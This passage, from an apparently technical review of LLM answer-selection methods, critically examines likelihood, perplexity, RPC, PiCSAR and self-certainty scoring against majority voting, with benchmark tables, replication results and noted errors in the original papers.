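error = (1 − q)ⁿ × q(2I − q) + (q − I)²

They again call the first term the estimation error. It is negative for a wrong trace, because a wrong trace that is never sampled keeps the ideal confidence of 0. The error's size shrinks exponentially with n, whereas voting's shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Zhou, Tan and colleagues conclude that likelihood needs fewer samples than voting but has a larger model error.

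An experiment in the paper's first version, *Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), fits this description. They drew one to six samples per GSM8K question from the mathematics model InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B. Accuracy with perplexity levelled off by three samples, at a lower level than with voting, which had not levelled off by six. A variant of voting that counted identical traces instead of identical answers did worst, as one would expect, since sampled traces are almost never identical.

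### Does the theory explain the difference?

The exponential rate depends on the trace's probability q, which is tiny for any ordinary trace. Candidate A in the multiplication example has only 100 tokens and a log-likelihood of −20, so its probability is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. With 128 samples, the most that Zhou, Tan and colleagues used, (1 − q)ⁿ falls from 1 to 0.9999997. Reducing it to 0.5 would take about 336 million samples. They acknowledge that the advantage fades when probabilities are very low, but treat this as a special case even though it is normal for whole reasoning traces.

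The squared error also measures calibration, while selection depends only on how the candidates are ranked. Suppose one score gives the correct candidate 0.02 and a wrong one 0.01. The squared errors add up to 0.96, but the ranking is right. Another score gives them 0.50 and 0.51, which lowers the total to 0.51 but ranks the wrong candidate first.

For the same reason, the 1/n rate makes voting look slower than it is. This rate describes how quickly the vote share approaches p, but voting can return the right answer long before the share is accurate. If the most probable answer leads a rival by δ in probability, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of the rival tying or winning is at most exp(−nδ²/2), which itself falls exponentially with n. In the example with 6,000 correct traces, the lead over the stereotyped answer is 0.55, so this chance is at most about 5% with 20 samples and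 0.006% with 64.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues also prove that voting's model error is never larger than likelihood's if there are infinitely many samples and every wrong trace leads to a different answer. The second assumption excludes shared errors, which are the main weakness of voting. In the three-trace example, two wrong traces share an answer, and voting has the larger model error, at 0.72 compared with 0.54 for likelihood.

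Even where the assumption holds, the comparison favours voting because the proof adds up voting's errors over answers but likelihood's errors over traces. With 6,000 correct traces, the right answer adds 0.16 to voting's total, while its traces add almost 6,000 to likelihood's. The gap between these totals is weak evidence about which method returns the right answer more often. Voting usually does better in experiments, but this is probably because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, as Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed.

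### Combining the two

Zhou, Tan and colleagues designed a hybrid, called Reasoning-pruning Perplexity Consistency (RPC), to combine the fast convergence they attribute to likelihood with the lower model error of voting. For each question, it takes the sampled traces and their probabilities and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit two overlapping Weibull distributions (a flexible family of curves for positive numbers) to the probabilities, one for a high group and one for a low group.
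2. Discard the traces that more likely belong to the low group, unless their probability is at least the average for the pool.
3. Add up the probabilities of the remaining traces for each answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

They call the third step perplexity consistency and also test it alone. For an answer with total probability p, spread equally over k traces, they derive an estimation error that shrinks with (1 − p/k)ⁿ, where n is the number of samples. Since p/k is the probability of a single trace, the error again barely shrinks for realistic traces. Even in the example with 6,000 correct traces, the factor is 0.987 after 128 samples.

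The formula also has a mistake. With no samples, the estimate is 0 and the squared error for a right answer must be 1, but the formula gives 1 − p². The proof uses the variance of the estimate where it should use the squared distance from p. Correcting this would not change the rate.

With whole-trace probabilities, the third step would work badly. In the same example, 20 samples contain about 12 correct traces, whose probabilities add up to 0.12%, while the stereotyped trace alone contributes 5% once sampled. The correct traces would need about 870 samples to reach the same total. The 59.9% that Wang, Wei and colleagues measured with whole-response weights is consistent with this.

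The experiments, however, appear to use per-token averages. Zhou, Tan and colleagues report the expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. For perplexity, accuracy and calibration error add up to 94–96% on all four mathematics benchmarks. If the scores are overconfident throughout, this sum is the average confidence. An average near 95% is normal for a per-token probability and corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.05, but the probability of a whole response of ordinary length would be close to zero. On AIME, a confidence close to zero would give a calibration error of about 6%, the same as the accuracy, but the reported error is 89%.

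Other details support this reading. The paper describes perplexity confidence as a geometric mean of token probabilities. An illustration in its first version shows eight traces whose probabilities add up to 340%, but the whole-trace probabilities of different traces cannot total more than 100%. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, applied the released code to new tasks using each trace's mean log-probability.

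The theorems require q to be the probability of sampling the trace, but the experiments use a per-token average. An average of 0.95 does not mean that the model writes that trace 95% of the time, so (1 − q)ⁿ is no longer the chance of missing the trace in n samples. The theorems therefore apply to a different method, which would hardly converge. RPC may still work, but the evidence for it is the measured accuracy.

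### Measured accuracy

The main experiments used InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B at a temperature of 1, with 64 samples per question on MATH and 128 on the other benchmarks. MathOdyssey and OlympiadBench contain harder problems, up to olympiad level, and the AIME set contains 993 problems from 1983 to 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Perplexity | Voting | RPC |
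|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.99 | 50.57 | 51.95 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.35 | 28.25 | 31.62 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.27 | 11.07 | 11.14 |
| AIME | 5.96 | 9.40 | 9.74 |

Majority voting beat perplexity on all four benchmarks. RPC beat voting by 1.29 points on average, but about two thirds of that gain came from MathOdyssey, which has only 387 problems. On OlympiadBench, the gain was less than one problem out of 1,284.

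Zhou, Tan and colleagues also report that RPC matched the best accuracy of voting with at least 50% fewer samples. On MATH, it needed 32 samples instead of 64. Counting the samples saved can make a small gain in accuracy look large. Voting's accuracy levels off as the pool grows, so a method that is slightly more accurate at every pool size will reach voting's final accuracy with far fewer samples.

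Perplexity consistency alone behaved much like an ordinary vote, as expected if the weights are all near 0.95. On MathOdyssey, it needed 112 samples, the same number as voting, to reach nearly the same accuracy, while on MATH it needed half as many samples as voting. The paper reports that it also halved the number of samples on AIME, although the listed accuracies are 9.00% for perplexity consistency and 9.40% for voting. Most of RPC's gain therefore seems to come from discarding low-probability traces before the vote.

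The gain also depends on the model. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, RPC was never more than 0.6 points better than voting. Perplexity did much worse with this model, scoring 42.51% on MATH, compared with 53.33% for voting.

Perplexity also sometimes beats voting. For the smaller InternLM2-Math-Plus 1.8B on MathOdyssey, perplexity scored 16.56%, voting 14.52% and RPC 16.35%. Zhou, Tan and colleagues attribute this to perplexity's low model error on that benchmark, which restates the result in the terms of their theory. Perplexity's lead over voting is about eight problems, and the same model did better with voting on the other three benchmarks.

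Perplexity also beat voting on two benchmarks with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With 16 samples, perplexity scored 60.04% to voting's 57.22% on MathOdyssey, and 72.92% to 70.40% on AIME. Voting was ahead by less than half a percentage point on MATH and OlympiadBench, and by about two points on science and logic questions. RPC had the highest accuracy on all six benchmarks, including 76.47% on AIME. But for this model, Zhou, Tan and colleagues computed probabilities only from the text after the thinking section. That leaves out the long trace, where loops and differences in length distort perplexity most, so these results don't show that the perplexity of a full reasoning trace would do as well.

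### The 2026 replication

Cho and Kweon first ran the released code on the traces that Zhou, Tan and colleagues had published. Averaged over the four mathematics benchmarks, they obtained 21.89% for perplexity, 24.82% for voting and 26.15% for RPC, almost identical to the original 21.90%, 24.82% and 26.11%. This confirms the calculation, but the rerun used the same traces, so it could not show whether RPC's gain would recur with new samples.

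They then sampled eight new responses per question from Qwen3-8B. The tasks included Korean legal citations, relevance grades for Korean court precedents, first-order logic (FOLIO) and logical reasoning (LogiQA). The table gives the percentage accuracy for all tasks except database queries and logical fallacies.

| Task | Perplexity | Voting | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 18.7 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
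| Precedent grades | 42.8 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| FOLIO | 42.8 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| LogiQA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |

The difference between RPC and voting was not statistically significant on any task. The largest gaps in the table are on FOLIO, where perplexity scores more than 15 points below both voting and RPC. The program could extract a label from only 74% of the FOLIO responses, so selecting by perplexity may again have favoured responses without a usable answer.

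Zhou, Tan and colleagues had used many more samples, so Cho and Kweon tested whether increasing the number would help. On 80 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to write database queries, RPC went from 0.9 points behind voting with 8 samples to 2.5 points ahead with 32, but that lead came from two questions. When they enlarged the set to 200 questions, RPC fell 0.25 points behind voting.

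The replication does not rule out a small benefit. With 80 questions, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, but the original average gain was 1.29 points. None of the new tasks used the 64 to 128 samples of the original experiments. The replication does show that a developer with eight samples per question should not expect a noticeable improvement over plain voting.

Cho and Kweon give one example from the legal task in which probability did correct the vote. The model had to list the statutes cited in a sentence from a Korean court decision. The right answer was Article 139 of the Civil Procedure Act alone. Most of the eight responses wrongly added an article of the Civil Act, and one of these longer lists won the vote. The two correct responses had a mean log-probability of −0.12, compared with −0.16 for a response with the winning list, so perplexity and RPC selected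 the right answer.

The margin was thin, however, because another wrong response also had −0.12 after rounding. Voting would also have worked if it had counted each article separately, rather than treating every list as a separate answer, and kept the articles that appeared in more than half of the responses. Cho and Kweon print five of the eight responses. All five include Article 139, and the three wrong ones each add a different article, so this method would have returned Article 139 alone without using any probabilities.

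## Adding the probability of the final answer

The sum and the mean treat the final answer as a few more tokens at the end of the text. In a trace of several thousand tokens, small variations in wording can easily outweigh the model's uncertainty about the answer. To address this, Leang and colleagues proposed PiCSAR (2025; published in *Findings of ACL 2026*), which scores the answer separately.

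### How PiCSAR scores a candidate

PiCSAR is a form of best-of-N selection and needs no training. It works as follows:

1. Sample several reasoning traces, asking the model to end each one by stating its final answer.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of each trace's tokens. This is the sequence log-likelihood from the earlier experiments, here called the trace term.
3. Extract the final answer from each trace.
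4. Give the model the trace together with a prompt that asks for the final answer, and compute the log-probability of the extracted answer. This is the answer term.
5. Add the two terms and return the candidate with the highest total.

For a question x, a trace r, an answer y and the added prompt a, the score is

score(r, y) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x)

Unlike the trace term, the answer term needs another run of the model for each candidate. In that run, the model only scores the answer that the trace already gave.

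If a trace contains no answer, the program sets the answer term to −10. Leang and colleagues also tried −20 and −100, and accuracy was 53.4% every time. The wording of the added prompt also mattered little, with five versions giving accuracies between 54.0% and 54.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500.

One PiCSAR example illustrates the purpose of the answer term. Judy reads for 15 minutes on each of seven nights, at a rate of two pages per 1.5 minutes, and then reads another 100 pages the next week. One candidate divides 105 minutes by 1.5, omits the multiplication by two, and answers 170 pages. Another includes it and correctly answers 240. The two traces are similar in structure and length, so the trace term hardly separates them. The model gives the wrong answer a lower probability when prompted for the answer again, and PiCSAR picks the correct candidate.

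### Why the answer needs its own prompt

Without the added prompt, the method would be the same as ranking by the sum, because the log-probability of a trace plus that of the answer that follows it is, by the chain rule, the log-probability of the whole text. The code of Scorio, a software library of selection methods, splits one stream of tokens into a trace and an answer. In its example, the trace has a log-likelihood of −0.6 and the answer −0.4, so the joint score is −1.0, which is also the sum over all four tokens. Without length normalisation, this version therefore gives the same ranking as the sum.

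Leang and colleagues give a different reason for the prompt. After a trace, the model might continue reasoning instead of stating an answer, so the probability of the answer at that point is not well defined. The prompt, which comes with five worked examples, signals that an answer should come next.

With the added prompt, the score is also no longer the probability of any single text. The answer counts twice, once at the end of the trace and again under the new prompt. In the published algorithm, the model sees the same trace from which the program extracted the answer, so a high answer term may partly reflect how readily the model copies a number it has just read.

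Copying can't fully explain the answer term, though. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the average answer term for correct responses was −4.21, or a probability of about 1.5%. For Gemma-2-9B, it was −0.37, or about 69%. Llama may have assigned more probability to a different format, such as one with an opening phrase or a dollar sign before the answer. If so, the term also measures whether the extracted answer is in a format the model is likely to produce.

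Leang and colleagues interpret the answer term as measuring how well the trace supports its conclusion. But *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), which examines PiCSAR among other confidence scores, cites earlier evidence that models can reach a correct answer without following the steps they wrote. A model may also be confident in an answer because the question is easy or the answer is familiar.

### Which term decides

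The trace term covers hundreds or thousands of tokens and the answer term only a few, so the trace term is usually much larger in magnitude. But selection depends on how much each term varies between candidates. The table compares correct and incorrect responses on MATH500. Each gap is the difference between their average log-probabilities, and each effect size is that gap divided by the term's standard deviation.

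| Model | Gap, trace term | Gap, answer term | Effect size, trace term | Effect size, answer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 168.3 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 253.8 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.5 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The gaps and effect sizes imply that the trace term's standard deviation is about 7 times the answer term's for Llama-3.1-8B and about 130 times for the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, so the answer term can change the choice only when two traces have almost the same log-likelihood.

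Based on Llama-3.1-8B, Leang and colleagues conclude that the trace term predicts correctness better than the answer term. For all three reasoning models, however, the answer term has the larger effect size. Adding raw log-probabilities gives the answer term the least influence on those same models, because a term's influence depends on how much it varies, not how reliable it is.

The length-normalised variant, PiCSAR-N, divides the trace term by the number of tokens in the trace but leaves the answer term unchanged. This removes the direct penalty for length, but it also gives the answer term more influence than the trace term, so the ranking is closer to one based on the answer term alone. Suppose trace A has 200 tokens, a trace term of −40 and an answer term of −2, while trace B has 300 tokens, a trace term of −75 and an answer term of −0.5. PiCSAR ranks A higher, by −42 to −75.5. PiCSAR-N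 ranks B higher, by −0.75 to −2.2, although B's trace is less probable both in total and per token.

Leang and colleagues introduced PiCSAR-N mainly to check that PiCSAR doesn't succeed just by penalising long responses. But PiCSAR-N may do well because the answer term dominates its score, in which case its results would be weak evidence about why the original score works.

### Accuracy by quadrant

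Leang and colleagues split Llama-3.1-8B's responses to MATH500 at the median of each term, which gives four groups. The table shows each group's accuracy.

| | High answer term | Low answer term |
|---|---|---|
| High trace term | 71.7% | 62.2% |
| Low trace term | 39.0% | 31.6% |

Accuracy is 31 to 33 points higher when the trace term is high and 7 to 10 points higher when the answer term is high. Both terms therefore seem informative, the trace term much more so.

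However, these groups pool responses to different questions. An easy question tends to have a short solution, a confident answer and many correct responses, so its candidates will often fall in the top left cell together. The pooled AUROC has the same problem.

In another analysis, they ranked the six candidates for each question by PiCSAR score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top candidate was right 53.3% of the time, the third 48.8% and the last 44.2%. The top and bottom candidates differ by 9 points in accuracy, compared with 40 for the top and bottom quadrants. For the other four models without long reasoning, the difference between the top and bottom candidates was only 4 to 5 points.

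How well the answer term predicts correctness also depends on the model. In logistic regressions by Leang and colleagues, each extra unit of answer log-probability multiplied the odds of being correct by about 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 for Qwen3-14B. But more confident models were not always more accurate. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, had the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. Raw scores are therefore unreliable for comparing candidates from different models.

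### How much the answer term adds

The best test of the answer term is to remove it and measure the change in accuracy. Leang and colleagues did this and also tested the answer term alone. The table shows percentage accuracy for three models, with Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode turned off.

| Model and selector | MATH500, 6 samples | MATH500, 32 samples | GPQA-Diamond, 6 samples | GPQA-Diamond, 32 samples |
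|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer term | 49.27 | 50.20 | 28.62 | 29.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PiCSAR | 53.33 | 53.87 | 29.80 | 33.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PiCSAR-N | 51.53 | 51.60 | 30.81 | 30.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, answer term | 46.47 | 46.33 | 34.01 | 38.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PiCSAR | 46.53 | 47.13 | 32.32 | 34.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PiCSAR-N | 46.60 | 46.93 | 35.35 | 38.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer term | 71.07 | 71.20 | 51.01 | 43.43 |
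| Qwen3-8B, PiCSAR | 73.67 | 73.40 | 46.98 | 43.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, PiCSAR-N | 73.80 | 72.13 | 47.98 | 44.95 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, PiCSAR beat the trace term alone by only 0.26 points with 6 samples, well within the noise, but by 2.34 points with 32 samples. The gap widened mainly because the trace term did worse with more samples, while PiCSAR improved slightly. The answer term may help avoid selecting samples with extreme scores that appear in large pools, such as short texts that stop before reaching a conclusion.

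Some of that protection could come from the −10 that PiCSAR assigns to traces without an answer, which acts as a soft filter. One could test this by removing those traces and comparing the trace term with PiCSAR on the rest.

The benefit is small but fairly consistent. Across five models, four benchmarks and two pool sizes, PiCSAR beat the trace term alone in 37 of 40 comparisons, by an average of about 0.8 points. The other two benchmarks are GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems. Most of the individual differences could be noise, but chance alone would rarely put the same method ahead so often, even though the comparisons are not fully independent.

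The answer term alone did worse than PiCSAR in all ten comparisons on MATH500, but better in four of the ten on GPQA-Diamond, by 1.7 to 4.9 points. Answer length may explain the difference. The answer term is a sum over the answer's tokens, so it favours short answers. That can mislead on MATH500, where one candidate may answer with a single digit and another with a long expression. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so its answers can all be single letters of equal length.

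As expected, PiCSAR-N often behaves like the answer term alone. For Gemma-2-9B on GPQA-Diamond with 32 samples, PiCSAR-N scored 38.05% and the answer term scored 38.22%, while the mean log-probability of the trace scored 27.95%.

The PiCSAR-N results for the two largest models are not reliable. For Llama-3.1-70B, all eight standard errors and four of the eight accuracies are identical to those for Qwen3-8B. The PiCSAR-N row for Qwen3-32B overlaps in the same way with the row for Llama-3.1-70B's mean log-probability. These are probably copying errors. One affected figure is a 10.18-point gain on MATH500, which was presented as a main result in an earlier abstract but is missing from the abstract in the ACL proceedings.

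### Results for reasoning models

For reasoning models, Leang and colleagues sampled six candidates per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, single sample | 37.96 | 29.63 | 42.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, voting | 38.89 | 25.00 | 42.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer term | 42.22 | 32.22 | 48.99 |
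| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, PiCSAR | 47.78 | 33.33 | 47.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, single sample | 49.44 | 41.30 | 46.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, voting | 47.78 | 38.33 | 44.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer term | 50.00 | 44.44 | 53.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, PiCSAR | 61.11 | 51.11 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, single sample | 75.37 | 67.04 | 54.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, voting | 77.23 | 65.56 | 54.21 |
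| Qwen3-8B, answer term | 76.67 | 73.33 | 60.61 |
| Qwen3-8B, PiCSAR | 81.33 | 68.89 | 59.43 |

PiCSAR was more accurate than a single sample in all nine cases. The gains highlighted in the ACL abstract, 11.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.81 on AIME 2025, match PiCSAR's improvement over a single sample with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Most of that lead comes from the trace term. On AIME 2025, the trace term alone also scored 51.11%, so the answer term contributed none of the 9.81-point lead. On AIME 2024, the answer term contributed about 3 of the 11.7 points. Over all six AIME results, PiCSAR beat the trace term three times, tied twice and lost once. The average gain was about one point, which is less than one problem in a set of 30. Since the trace term penalises length and wrong traces tend to be much longer, PiCSAR's success on AIME may come largely from choosing shorter traces.

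On GPQA-Diamond, the answer term alone beat PiCSAR by 0.8 to 1.7 points for all three models. This fits the effect sizes on MATH500, where the answer term separated correct from incorrect responses better than the trace term did. PiCSAR might do better if its two terms had similar influence on the sum, for example if each were divided by its standard deviation across the candidates for a question.

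### Letting a smaller model score the answer

The model that scores the answer can differ from the one that wrote the trace. A developer could use a large, expensive model to generate the traces and compute the trace term, then use a small local model to compute the answer term. Leang and colleagues tried many such pairs and found that accuracy stayed about the same, dropping only slightly even when the scoring model was much smaller. They conclude that the answer term transfers between models and captures a stable property of the reasoning.

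The test can't establish that, because PiCSAR depends so little on the answer term. With six samples on MATH500, dropping the term lowered accuracy by 0.20 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.14 points for Qwen3-8B. A scoring model that gave every answer the same probability would have the same effect as dropping the term. Swapping the scoring model while ranking by the answer term alone, or with PiCSAR-N, would be more informative.

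The experiment suggests that a small scoring model is unlikely to do much harm. But a developer who wants to save computation could get nearly the same accuracy in these cases by leaving out the answer term.

### A weak voting baseline

Leang and colleagues present PiCSAR as better than majority voting, often with far fewer samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, PiCSAR scored 53.33% with 6 samples, while voting scored 46.33% with 6 and 50.13% with 32. However, greedy decoding scored 50.40% with a single response.

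Voting did poorly throughout these experiments. For the five models without long reasoning, it beat greedy decoding in only 20 of 40 comparisons and was 0.3 points worse on average. Even with 16 or 32 samples, it lost to a single greedy response in 9 of 20 comparisons. Beating voting with fewer samples is therefore not a strong result. PiCSAR gained about 2.3 points on average over greedy decoding with 16 or 32 samples, but it lost 4.8 points for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond.

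Other researchers have found voting much more useful. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 points over greedy decoding in the 2022 experiments. Kang and colleagues found that voting beat best-of-N selection by self-certainty on mathematics problems with clear final answers.

The sampling settings may explain part of the difference. Leang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.6. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, any token with a probability above 60% is always chosen, so the samples stay close to the greedy response and their errors are more likely to coincide. Kang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which allows more variety, for the same Llama model on LiveBench-Math.

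But the samples did vary. Llama-3.1-8B's pools of 32 contained a correct answer for 82% of the MATH500 questions, far above its greedy accuracy. Low diversity is even less likely to explain the results for the reasoning models, which Leang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95. For these models, voting over six samples was less accurate than a single random sample in four of the six AIME results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers should seldom agree and voting should usually help. The small number of problems may partly explain why it often didn't. The program may also have counted unreadable answers as votes.

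PiCSAR may also do worse than a well-run majority vote on many questions because, like selection by likelihood, it ignores how many other traces reached the same answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) similarly argues that when sampling methods favour traces and answers with a high joint probability, different derivations of the same answer compete instead of jointly supporting it.

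Combining PiCSAR with voting could address that problem. Leang and colleagues used PiCSAR scores as weights in the voting method of Taubenfeld and colleagues. For Gemma-2-9B on MATH500 with six samples, this weighted vote scored 51.33%, compared with 46.53% for PiCSAR alone and 41.60% for plain voting. If these figures are correct, the gain from combining the two methods is far larger than what the answer term contributes.

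However, the table with these results contains serious errors. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, some weighted votes exceed oracle accuracy, which is impossible (Llama-3.1-8B with 32 samples and Qwen3-8B with 6). The table also repeats the weighted-voting results for Qwen3-8B under Qwen3-32B. The latest version of the paper still has both errors. Its table for reasoning models also lists an accuracy of 89.67% for PiCSAR-N with Qwen3-8B on MATH500, above the oracle accuracy of 84.00%. The weighted-voting experiments therefore need to be rerun before anyone relies on the reported gains.

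## Scores from the full next-token distribution

Likelihood and perplexity use only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. But at every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. Distributional scores measure how concentrated these probabilities are, regardless of which token is sampled.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.85 and three others have 0.05 each. Sampling the most likely token adds −0.16 to the sequence log-likelihood, while sampling one of the others adds −3.00. A distributional score at this position is the same whichever token is sampled. An unlikely token can lower the score only at later positions, if it makes the next-token distributions there less concentrated.

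### Entropy, Gini concentration and self-certainty

Write V for the size of the vocabulary and pⱼ for the probability of its j-th token. Kang and colleagues compare several scores for a single position, including these:

- negative entropy = Σ pⱼ log pⱼ
- Gini concentration = Σ pⱼ²
- self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

A candidate's score is the average of a per-position measure of its next-token distributions, and higher values mean more concentrated distributions. Negative entropy is the expected log-probability of a token sampled from the distribution, so it resembles the mean log-probability but doesn't depend on which token was sampled there. Gini concentration is the probability that two tokens sampled independently from the distribution are the same.

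Self-certainty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's distribution differs from the uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. The order of the two distributions matters, and self-certainty puts the uniform one first. In the reverse order, the divergence equals log V minus the entropy, where V is the vocabulary size, and would rank candidates exactly as negative entropy does. The two scores differ only in that entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally.

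The table gives all three for two invented distributions over four tokens.

| Probabilities | Negative entropy | Gini concentration | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.59 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.48 | 1.27 |

For the top row, self-certainty is −(log 3.4 + 3 log 0.2)/4 = 0.90. Negative entropy and Gini concentration are higher in the top row, where one token is much more probable than the others, but self-certainty is higher in the bottom row. This is because two of the bottom row's tokens are very improbable, even though the other two are almost equally likely.

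### The weight of unlikely tokens

If the probabilities of the two unlikely tokens in the bottom row each fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, self-certainty rises from 1.27 to 3.57. Negative entropy rises only from −0.79 to −0.70, and Gini concentration from 0.48 to 0.50.

The effect is stronger in a real vocabulary, where the most likely token has a weight of only 1/128,000. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.99 increases self-certainty almost entirely by making the other tokens less probable. If their probabilities all fall by a factor of 50, self-certainty rises by log 50, or about 3.9. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds another 4.6, while Gini concentration rises only from 0.98 to nearly 1. Self-certainty can therefore separate candidates at positions where the next token is almost certain and the other two scores barely change.

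These differences may not mean much. Llama's self-certainty on mathematics problems is typically around 17, which implies that the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the vocabulary is about 3 in 10 trillion. Training does little to make such small probabilities accurate, because changing them hardly affects how well the model predicts real text. A program must compute the score before top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens, because a single probability of zero makes self-certainty infinite.

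Kang and colleagues tested a version that replaces the uniform distribution with the frequencies of tokens in Llama's own solutions to MATH training problems, which gives rare tokens much less weight. In one run with 64 samples, accuracy on MATH barely changed, from 56.46% to 56.78%, so the rare tokens seem to add little there. On GSM8K it fell from 88.55% to 86.35%, which they attribute to the different mix of tokens in that benchmark.

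They also give a theoretical argument for self-certainty. A small training step that makes a particular token more likely raises self-certainty if and only if that token's probability is already above the Gini concentration. In the top row of the table, training on the token with probability 0.85 would raise self-certainty, and training on one with probability 0.05 would lower it. Ordinary training should therefore tend to raise self-certainty. But the result holds whether or not the token is correct, so it does not show that a model with high self-certainty is correct.

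One of their examples shows how the score can work. Two candidates continue the same partial solution from x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One wrongly factors the left side as (x − 4)², and the other correctly applies the quadratic formula. The wrong candidate has slightly lower, and so better, perplexity (1.18 against 1.21), but the correct one has higher self-certainty (17.02 against 14.49). The correct candidate's lead in self-certainty already appears at the first token. Both first tokens come from the same distribution because the preceding text is identical, so this lead must come from the distribution that follows the token.

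### Self-certainty compared with voting

In their main experiment, Kang and colleagues again sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged five runs. They used three mathematics benchmarks and CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 32 samples for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other benchmarks. The last two rows combine self-certainty with voting, using a parameter p.

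| Selector | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Perplexity | 18.32 | 87.81 | 51.96 | 45.10 |
| Self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority voting | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Rank-weighted voting, p = 0.7 | 26.36 | 91.04 | 63.85 | 50.65 |
| Rank-weighted voting, p = 1.2 | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

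Self-certainty beat perplexity on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but lost to voting on all four, by 2.1 to 6.7 points. More samples did not close the gap. On MATH, voting's lead grew from 4.0 points with 8 samples to 6.7 with 64. On every benchmark, voting over 8 samples beat self-certainty with the largest pool. Kang and colleagues attribute the losses to candidates with misleadingly high confidence scores, which best-of-N selection returns whenever they appear among the samples.

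The version published at NeurIPS 2025 adds results for two reward models on two of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, a process reward model for mathematics reached 95.15%, about four points above the best result in the table. On CRUXEval-O, it scored 48.61%, lower than voting did.

Later studies also found that self-certainty alone is less accurate than voting. Zhou and colleagues used a version that averages over only the 20 most likely tokens, with 256 responses per question from five reasoning models. Best-of-N selection with this score had an average accuracy of 73.85%, compared with 78.71% for voting. On AIME 2025, the gap was almost ten points. *VisConf* (2026) found that on questions about images, self-certainty's average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.6 points lower than voting's in all three comparisons.

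Self-certainty carries some information about correctness. On MATH's Level 4 problems, correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. But that comparison pools different questions, and self-certainty generally fell as problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect responses. When Zhou and colleagues compared only responses to the same question, their version of self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.615, and negative entropy had an AUROC of 0.532.

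Self-certainty also depends on the kind of text. In the same study, it averaged 19.5 for tokens containing digits and 11.7 for ordinary word tokens. By these averages, changing a tenth of a candidate's tokens from ordinary words to digits would raise its score by about 0.8, even if its reasoning were no better. Differences between candidates for one question can be about that small.

Self-certainty may work better when used to choose between shorter pieces of text. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) samples several versions of the next reasoning step, keeps the one with the highest self-certainty, and continues from there. In several cases, this matched or beat voting while generating a similar number of tokens.

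### Rank-weighted voting

Voting can take confidence into account without relying on a single candidate. The simplest way is to add up the self-certainty of all candidates with the same answer. On MATH with 64 samples, this scored 63.51%, almost the same as plain voting, while averaging self-certainty for each answer scored only 32.94%. The 2022 experiments with PaLM showed the same pattern for per-token probabilities.

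Sums also depend on an arbitrary constant. Leaving V out of the logarithm in the formula adds log V (about 11.8 for Llama) to every score, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the weights more equal.

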